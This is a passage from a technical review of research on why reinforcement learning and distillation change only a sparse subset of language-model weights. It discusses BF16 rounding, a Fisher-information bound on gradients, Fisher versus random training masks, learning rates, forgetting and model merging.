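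The test does not separate structure from rounding, however, because rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns neighboring weights of 0.1 and 0.001 into about 0.071 and 0.070. Before the rotation, a change of about 0.000004 could move the smaller weight to the next BF16 number. Afterwards, both weights need a change of about 0.00024. Rounding alone would therefore also make the changed positions differ. Reordering the heads moves the weights to other positions, so comparing runs position by position would miss the overlap even if training changed the same weights.

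### A bound on each gradient

Zhang and colleagues looked for a property of the model that predicts which gradients will be small, whatever the reward. They chose the diagonal Fisher, which Sung and colleagues had used to select masks in 2021. For parameter $i$, it is the average $F_i$ of $h_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the derivative of the log-probability of a response $y$ that the model writes to a prompt $x$. If $r$ is the reward for a response and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for that prompt, the expected gradient $g_i$ obeys a bound whose proof takes three lines:

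$$\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid x] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \partial_i \log \pi(y|x) = \partial_i \sum_y \pi(y|x) = 0$$

$$g_i = \partial_i\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}[r\, h_i] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r(x))\, h_i\big]$$

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r(x))^2\big]}\; \sqrt{F_i}$$

The first line holds because the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$ always sum to one. This lets us subtract the average reward in the second line without changing the result. The third line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

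The first factor in the bound measures how much the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter. The bound is then at most

$$|g_i| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{F_i}$$

A model with two responses, each with probability one half, can reach this limit. If $h_i$ is 1 for the correct response and −1 for the wrong one, then $F_i = 1$ and $g_i = \frac{1}{2}$. A small Fisher value guarantees a small expected gradient, but a large one does not guarantee a large gradient, because the gradient is zero for any parameter that affects only responses with equal rewards.

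A bound of the same form holds for supervised fine-tuning, but its first factor depends on how likely the model was to write the training answer itself. If a prompt has one training answer and the model gives it probability $p$, the factor is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 0.33 for $p = 0.9$ and about 32 for $p = 0.001$, and $p$ can be far lower for a long answer. The bound is therefore useful only for text close to what the model would write, which fits the earlier finding that training on such text left more weights unchanged. For other text the bound is loose, so the gradients may be large or small.

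Zhang and colleagues tested the connection on a 1.7-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning. They estimated the Fisher values from 800 responses and the gradient from eight responses to each of 300 other prompts. The 1% of parameters with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, while a random choice would include about 1%. The overlap was also far above chance in on-policy distillation. The pattern was fairly stable, with about 73% of the top 1% by Fisher value still in the top 1% after 1,000 steps.

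Part of this overlap may come from noise. The gradient estimate averages a limited number of responses, and its random error for a parameter also tends to grow with $\sqrt{F_i}$. A parameter with a high Fisher value could therefore appear to have a large gradient even if its true expected gradient were zero. Minibatch gradients contain the same kind of noise, so Fisher values can still predict which weights get large gradients in training.

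### Likely words that respond alike

Zhang and colleagues then asked why the Fisher values are low for most parameters when a model trains on its own text. Raising the model's scores for all next tokens by the same amount leaves their probabilities unchanged. A parameter therefore has little influence on them if changing it shifts the scores of all the likely tokens about equally. The Fisher value for one token position is the variance, under the model's probabilities, of the derivative of each token's score with respect to the parameter.

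Suppose the model gives "tea" and "coffee" probabilities of 49% each and "gravel" 2%. Suppose also that increasing a parameter raises the scores of both drinks at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the score of "gravel". The variance of these rates under the model's probabilities is about 0.02. If all three words were equally likely, it would be about 0.22.

They compared the real value with the value when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, keeping the model and the preceding text the same. Averaged over all parameters, the real value was 16% of the equal-probability value before training and 4% after 1,000 steps. They conclude that changing a parameter tends to affect likely next tokens in similar ways.

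However, the comparison changes two things at once, as they acknowledge, because the real probabilities are also much more concentrated. If one token had a probability of 99%, the variance would be small even if all the other tokens responded completely differently. The low ratio therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from similar responses and how much from the probability being concentrated on one token. The ratio was also low for parameters in general, not only for those with the lowest Fisher values, so it does little to explain why particular weights have low values. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how architecture and pretraining determine which weights those are.

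### Concentrated and diffuse changes

In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) combined rounding and the Fisher matrix in one experiment. They estimated the directions in which a small change would most affect the output of a 596-million-parameter model, using only the model's own answers, without rewards. About one parameter in 100,000 accounted for half of the squared length of the strongest direction.

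A shift along this direction of the size that Lin and colleagues measured after 40 training steps has a length of 0.0248. Half of its squared length comes from about 6,000 parameters, which move by about 0.0002 each on average, enough to change a BF16 weight of 0.02. The other half is spread over nearly 600 million parameters, which move by less than 0.000001 each, so rounding erases most of that half.

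Lin and colleagues applied this single shift to the original model without any reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose by 13.8 percentage points, and its answers became more than four times as long. Lin and colleagues interpret the shift as releasing a habit of longer reasoning that the model already had. They took the shift's direction from the original model but chose its size by looking at one trained with reinforcement learning.

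They then split the weight change from 40 steps of actual reinforcement learning into a part along six such directions and a diffuse remainder. The six directions alone gave about 60% of the gain in accuracy, and adding the remainder gave nearly all of the rest. The split had to account for rounding, because when they removed the six directions in FP32 and rounded afterwards, accuracy fell to near that of the untrained model, which hid the remainder's contribution.

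The share of the reward gradient's squared length that was common to different sets of problems fell from between 11% and 22% at step 10 to between 1.5% and 3.6% by step 20. From then on, accuracy improved through diffuse changes that built up in the FP32 copies of weights whose BF16 values had not yet changed. A weight's BF16 value can therefore stay the same for many steps while training moves its FP32 copy toward a useful change. The detailed decomposition covers one small model and mathematics problems, although the diffuse part also improved accuracy in two other models.

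### Which explanations conflict

The dispute between the rounding explanation and the three gates is mostly about what needs explaining. *The Path Not Taken* argues that precision amplifies the sparsity but cannot cause it, since the training program keeps its optimizer state in FP32. Miahi and Belilovsky reply in effect that the model still computes with BF16 weights, so small steps don't affect the computation until enough of them add up. Both sides accept that a higher learning rate removes much of the sparsity. The number of weights that change depends on the size of the steps, how much they cancel and the BF16 gap. The pretrained model influences which weights change, at least through their sizes, but the evidence so far doesn't distinguish this effect from a preference for particular directions.

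The claims about Adam are compatible. Adam limits every step to a small multiple of the learning rate, which keeps most steps below the BF16 threshold at the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning. SGD has no such limit, so a sudden large gradient could move many weights at once. But with the gradients and learning rates that Mukherjee and colleagues used, most SGD steps were even smaller than Adam's.

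A low Fisher value means a small expected gradient, which under SGD produces a short step that is lost in rounding to BF16. Adam's steps do not depend on the overall scale of a parameter's gradients, so the Fisher bound does not explain why stored weights stay the same under AdamW, which most reinforcement learning runs use. Zhang and colleagues note that their result concerns expected gradients at a single step, and that accumulated changes also depend on noise, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

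None of the four explanations attributes the unchanged weights to the preference for sparse solutions that theorists proved for gradient descent and SGD in diagonal networks. Those proofs concern which exact fit to the training data a small network reaches from its starting weights, and they would hold even with unlimited numerical precision. In a diagonal network, large weights get large gradients and move the most, while small weights stay near zero. In a language model with BF16 weights, by contrast, large weights are the most likely to keep their stored values.

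## 2026: whether it matters which parameters are trained

Comparing stored weights shows which parameters changed during training, but not whether the model could have learned the same thing by changing others. Masks that limit training to a subset of parameters can test this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* and *The Path Not Taken* included mask experiments in 2025. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested masks in on-policy distillation, and Zhang and colleagues tested them in both distillation and reinforcement learning. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew their masks at random in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*.

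The scores in the table are percentages on mathematics or reasoning tests. The tests differ between groups, so scores are comparable only within a row or between rows for the same model and training method.

| Work, model and training | Share trained | How chosen | Learning rate | Score, chosen mask | Score, random mask of that size | Score, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B, DPO | about 20% | Changed in a full run | 0.0000005 | 41.9 | not tested | 40.3 |
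| Mukherjee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME | about 20% | Changed in a full run | 0.0000005 | 72.2 | not tested | 69.8 |
| *The Path Not Taken*, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 50% | Principal weights | 0.000001 | 55.4 | not tested | 58.6 |
| Same | 50% | All other weights | 0.000001 | 56.9 | not tested | 58.6 |
| Same | 59% | Smallest weights | 0.000001 | 57.8 | not tested | 58.6 |
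| Same | 74% | Non-principal or small | 0.000001 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, distillation | 17% to 30% | Changed in a full run | 0.000001 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, distillation | 33% | Changed in a full run | Same for all masks | 54.2 | 52.3 | 55.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reinforcement learning | 0.1% | Highest Fisher values | 0.0000005 | 51.4 | 23.9 | 56.4 |
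| Same | 1% | Highest Fisher values | 0.0000005 | 55.0 | 31.1 | 56.4 |
| Same | 5% | Highest Fisher values | 0.0000005 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Adewuyi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1% | Random | 0.0001 | | Equal or better for nearly all of 20 masks | Trained at 0.000001 |
| Same | 0.01% | Random | 0.001 to 0.004 | | Much worse | Trained at 0.000001 |

Mukherjee and colleagues do not give the size of their masks. The 20% is an estimate from the released DPO and PRIME models, in which 19% and 23% of the weights changed.

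### Retraining only what changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and listed the weights whose stored values had changed. They then retrained the original model with the same data and settings, updating only those weights. These models scored slightly higher than the normally trained ones, and under DPO the training loss was also lower. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of all weights under DPO and 90.5% under PRIME matched those of the normally trained model.

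These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. Every frozen weight matches automatically, because the mask froze only weights that the full run had left unchanged. The 6% of weights that differ for DPO were therefore all trained, and if the mask covered 19% of the weights, about a third of the trained weights ended at a different value. For PRIME the share would be about 40%. The two models matched completely within a tolerance of 0.0001, but at this learning rate Adam needs about 200 steps in one direction to move a weight that far. Many weights that training changed would also match the original model within that tolerance.

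The masks also came from a run that had already learned the task, and the experiment had no random mask for comparison. It shows that training the changed weights is enough for learning, but not that they work better than randomly chosen weights.

Yu and colleagues added the random comparison. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they report each run's highest average accuracy on two AIME mathematics competitions. The starting model scored about 26.8% in their tests. Measured from that score, the mask of changed weights kept about 95% of the gain from full training, and the random mask kept about 70%. The changed weights were therefore better to train than randomly chosen ones, but most of the improvement did not depend on choosing them.

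### How much different runs agree

If training could learn a task only by changing certain weights, separate runs should change the same ones. The table gives the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in another run, and the share expected if each run's changed weights had been chosen at random.

| Work | What differed between the runs | Also changed in the other run | Expected by chance | Ratio |
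|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 1.6 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 1.8 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Training data | 71.9% | 30.0% | 2.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Teacher | 78.5% | 30.2% | 2.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or distillation | 51.8% | 17.0% | 3.1 |

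The overlap is always well above chance, as it was in *The Path Not Taken*. But two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed still had a mismatch of about 40% between the sets of weights they changed. If both runs learned the task equally well, the task did not require changing one particular set of weights.

The ratios are also hard to interpret, because runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm had a higher ratio than runs that differed only in seed. This is probably because the runs in the seed comparison changed 37% of their weights, while the other two runs changed 13% and 23%. The first weights to change are small ones, whose updates are least likely to be lost to BF16 rounding, and they are the same weights in every run.

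Yu and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the overlap comes from weight size. The smallest tenth of the weights received 37% of the changes with DeepScaleR as teacher and 23% with JustRL. If the changes were otherwise random, this alone would raise the overlap between the two runs to about 1.4 times chance, while the observed overlap was 2.6 times chance. Dividing the weights into narrower size groups would explain more of the overlap, though perhaps not all of it.

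### Masks chosen before training

*The Path Not Taken* used only the starting model to choose which weights to train. It predicted that the principal weights could be left untrained, because reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing them. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst result. Training the weights that were non-principal or small, 74% of the total, came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps, and the model's output probabilities drifted from the starting model's at nearly the same rate as under full training.

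The advantage over a random mask of the same size is less certain. The average score across four tests differed by 1.5 points, and nearly all of that difference came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

Training only the principal weights may also have been slow rather than ineffective. Yu and colleagues measured 29.2% on AIME 2024 for the same starting model before any training. In *The Path Not Taken*, the model with only its principal weights trained scored 30.2% on that test after 320 steps and 34.1% after 500, while the fully trained model scored 37.0% and then 38.3%. The two research groups may have sampled answers differently, but the gap between the two trained models was closing when training stopped. *The Path Not Taken* used a learning rate of 0.000001 for all the masks, and at that rate large weights need many steps to reach a new BF16 value.

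A higher learning rate might have closed the gap, although a related experiment suggests otherwise. LoRA trains a low-rank matrix that it adds to each frozen weight matrix, and a variant called PiSSA initializes that low-rank matrix from the strongest directions of the original weights. *The Path Not Taken* reports that PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

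Zhang and colleagues used much smaller masks. They trained only the weights with the highest diagonal Fisher values for 1,000 updates and froze the rest. Each result in the table averages four training runs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the starting model scored 22.7%, and training all the weights raised this to 56.4%.

| Share of weights trained | Share of the gain kept, Fisher mask | Share of the gain kept, random mask |
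|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 93% | 11% |
| 1% | 96% | 25% |
| 5% | 99% | 74% |

Distillation gave a similar result. A Fisher mask with 1% of the weights kept 99% of the gain in average accuracy on AIME 2024, while random masks of that size scored 15.7%, slightly below the starting model's 16.3%.

### Random masks that work

Adewuyi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about random masks. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO for 100 to 150 steps on mathematics problems and on a task called Alphabet Sort, in which the model sorts a growing list of names. Each mask selected a random 1% of every weight tensor to train and stayed fixed throughout. Nearly all of the 20 masks matched or beat full training. Two masks typically shared 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance.

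They call this the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, after the lottery ticket hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a pretrained model contains a vast number of small sets of weights that can each learn the task, so there is no need to search for the right one. In further tests with five masks per size, performance stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at about 0.01%. Random masks also beat training only the first or last layer. Adewuyi and colleagues did not compare random masks with masks chosen by gradient or Fisher value. They also found that training broke down more often with masks than without.

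The explanation assumes that $r$ directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity that the Fisher matrix measures, where $r$ is far smaller than the number of weights $d$. Moving the weights in any other direction hardly affects the outputs, so a training step has only about $r$ directions to control, and a mask that selects more than $r$ weights may be able to control them all.

This works only if each sensitive direction is spread over many weights. If $v$ is such a direction, scaled to length 1, the assumption is

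$$\max_i |v_i| \le \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{d}}$$

for a modest constant $\mu$. If all weights contributed equally, each entry would be exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose a model has ten weights and its output is their sum, so the only sensitive direction is $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Full training might add 1 to every weight, which raises the output by 10. Changing any two weights by 5 each has the same effect. If the output is instead ten times the first weight plus the sum of the others, adding $(10, 1, \dots, 1)$ to the weights raises it by 109. A random pair of weights excludes the first weight four times out of five, and each of the two must then move 54.5 instead of 1 to match that increase.

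In the evenly spread case, training a mask of $k$ out of $d$ weights requires moving each one about $d/k$ times as far as full training would. The overall weight change is $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long, which is 10 times for a 1% mask and 100 times for a 0.01% mask. The proof must therefore also assume that steps stay small enough for a quadratic approximation, an assumption that is harder to satisfy with smaller masks.

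The evidence for the assumptions is limited. Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps and found an effective rank of about 44. But 150 gradients have a rank of at most 150, so the measurement can't rule out thousands of other sensitive directions. They also used gradients of the training objective, which depend on the rewards, instead of the Fisher matrix of the model's own answers.

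The spread assumption conflicts with other measurements. In *Steepest Paths First*, about 6,000 weights accounted for half the squared length of the most sensitive direction. A random 1% mask would contain about 60 of them, but a 0.01% mask would typically contain one or none. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest concentration. Their Fisher masks did much better than random ones at the same learning rate, which would not happen if every weight mattered about equally.

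### Learning rates and the conflict

A random 1% mask kept a quarter of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and all of it in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments. The most important difference between the experiments is probably the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate for full training, Fisher masks and random masks. Adewuyi and colleagues searched for a good rate for each mask size, and the best one was at least 100 times the rate for full training.

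Simple arithmetic shows why random masks need this. To first order, an Adam step that moves every free weight by the learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by

$$\eta \sum_{i \in \text{mask}} |g_i|$$

A random 1% of the weights accounts for about 1% of this sum, so the learning rate must be 100 times higher for each step to make the same progress. The table compares this rule with the rates that Adewuyi and colleagues used for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

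| Share trained | Learning rate | Multiple of the full-training rate | Multiple needed for equal progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.5% | 0.0001 | 100 | 200 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Close to full training or better |
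| 0.01% | 0.004 | 4,000 | 10,000 | Sharp drop |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Collapse |

The learning rates follow the rule until about the point where performance collapses. When only 0.01% of the weights are trained, equal progress would require steps of 0.01, about the size of a typical weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. Performance may therefore collapse because the steps become too large, not because the task needs a minimum number of weights. This would also explain why the smaller model's performance collapsed at about 49,000 weights, about a thousand times the effective rank of 44.

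At Zhang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0000005, 1,000 steps in the same direction move a weight by only about 0.0005. In their distillation runs, which had 20 updates at 0.000005, no weight could move much more than 0.0001. Training with Adewuyi and colleagues' 1% masks, by contrast, could move each weight by 0.01 in 100 steps. Models trained with random masks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore had little chance to learn. Fisher masks did well at the same learning rate because the weights they select have larger gradients, so each step reduces the loss more.

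The experiments also differ in model, number of steps and batch size, any of which could matter. Adewuyi and colleagues used batches of 512, while Zhang and colleagues used 32 answers per update, which gives noisier gradients. Training with a 100-fold higher learning rate may be less stable with such small batches.

A fair test would use one model and one dataset, and tune the learning rate separately for full training and for each kind and size of mask. It would choose the rates on problems outside the final test, and repeat each condition with several masks and training seeds. Comparing runs that changed the model's outputs by the same amount would be better still, since a mask that learns faster at one learning rate may simply have changed the model more. If random masks caught up with Fisher masks after tuning, the choice of weights would mainly affect the step size needed. If Fisher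 masks still worked at sizes where random masks failed at every learning rate, the choice would affect what a small mask can learn.

### Weights that change and weights that are needed

Comparing a model before and after training shows which weights changed, but not whether other weights could have learned the task. If retraining only the changed weights succeeds, they are sufficient to learn the task. Showing that they are necessary would require freezing them, training all the others with a well-chosen learning rate, and finding that the model fails to learn.

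The nearest experiment is the principal-only mask in *The Path Not Taken*, which trained only the weights that reinforcement learning tends to avoid. The model still improved. The random masks are stronger evidence that learning doesn't require training particular weights. A random 1% mask freezes about 99% of the weights a full run would have changed, yet models still learned with nearly all of Adewuyi and colleagues' masks. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the small set of weights that supports learning need not be unique.

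This helps explain why random masks can succeed even though different runs change many of the same weights. Full training at a low learning rate changes the weights that are easiest to change, and these are similar in every run. When a mask determines which weights can change and the learning rate is higher, training other weights can achieve the same result. Adewuyi and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result by Xu and Zhang for supervised fine-tuning, in which training a random 0.001% of the weights matched full training on language tasks, also at higher learning rates.

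The evidence comes from small models. The largest in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and they note that longer or more varied tasks might need more trainable weights.

### Forgetting

Adewuyi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training only a random subset of a model's weights makes it forget more of what it already knows than training all of them. Full reinforcement learning tends to leave principal weights alone, whereas a random mask includes some of them and forces training to use them.

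The ten-weight example also suggests that a mask may change unrelated outputs more than full training does. Full training adds 1 to every weight and the mask adds 5 to two of them, with the same effect on the task. Suppose that ten other outputs each depend on a different one of these weights. Full training changes each output by 1, while the mask changes two of them by 5 and leaves the rest alone, so the average squared change is 1 under full training and 5 under the mask. In a model that behaved this way, a 1% mask would produce an average squared change 100 times that of full training. Real models are not linear, and an unrelated skill may depend on many weights at once, so the example is only a reason to measure the effect.

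Fisher masks train the weights to which the model's answers are most sensitive. Those weights may also matter for other subjects, so changing them could cause more forgetting, though Fisher masks reach the same score with smaller steps than random masks need. The number of changed weights alone is a poor guide to forgetting, because it leaves out how far each weight moved and what else depends on it. Zhang and colleagues list the preservation of earlier abilities as future work.

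### Merging models

Sparse changes also seemed promising for model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one model without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. Another, called task arithmetic, computes each version's change from the original, $\delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, and adds the changes back with a chosen coefficient:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha \sum_t \delta_t$$

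Wu and colleagues found that two models' changes can conflict when merged, even if the models changed different weights. They merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Every merging method scored above the parents' average for two models from supervised fine-tuning, but below it for two from reinforcement learning. They call this the "sparsity curse". The comparison is not entirely even, because the supervised models started from low scores and had more room to improve.

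Wu and colleagues also compared the weight changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training had changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was close to zero in nearly every layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that independent runs find separate "shortcuts" to the same ability, partly because of the randomness of reinforcement learning.

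A cosine near zero is compatible with the overlap in positions that other groups found. If two runs change the same four weights by $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the positions match completely but the cosine is zero. Overlap in positions therefore doesn't show that two runs learned the same change. A low cosine also doesn't rule out a small shared component. If such a component made up 5% of each change's squared length and the rest were unrelated, the cosine would be only 0.05.

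Averaging two unrelated changes halves each of them, and rounding may erase some of the halved changes when the weights are stored in BF16. If one model moved a weight to the next BF16 number and the other left it unchanged, the average lies exactly halfway between the two numbers and rounds to one of them. But halving is probably not the whole problem, because task arithmetic, which can add changes without halving them, also lowered accuracy.

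The result is hard to reconcile with the low-dimensional argument. If two runs moved the outputs along the same few directions using different weights, averaging the weights should keep the gain, because half of each change would add up to the full effect. The failure of averaging suggests that the two runs changed the outputs in different ways or that the effects of weight changes do not simply add. This result is for fully trained models. Merging models trained with separate random masks would test the argument more directly, since almost no weights would conflict.

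Wu and colleagues propose a method for merging models trained by reinforcement learning. Where two models changed the same weight, the method uses Fisher information to favor the change that matters more to the task its model was trained on. It then drops small changes and rescales the rest. They report that it clearly outperformed existing merging methods on mathematics and coding tests.
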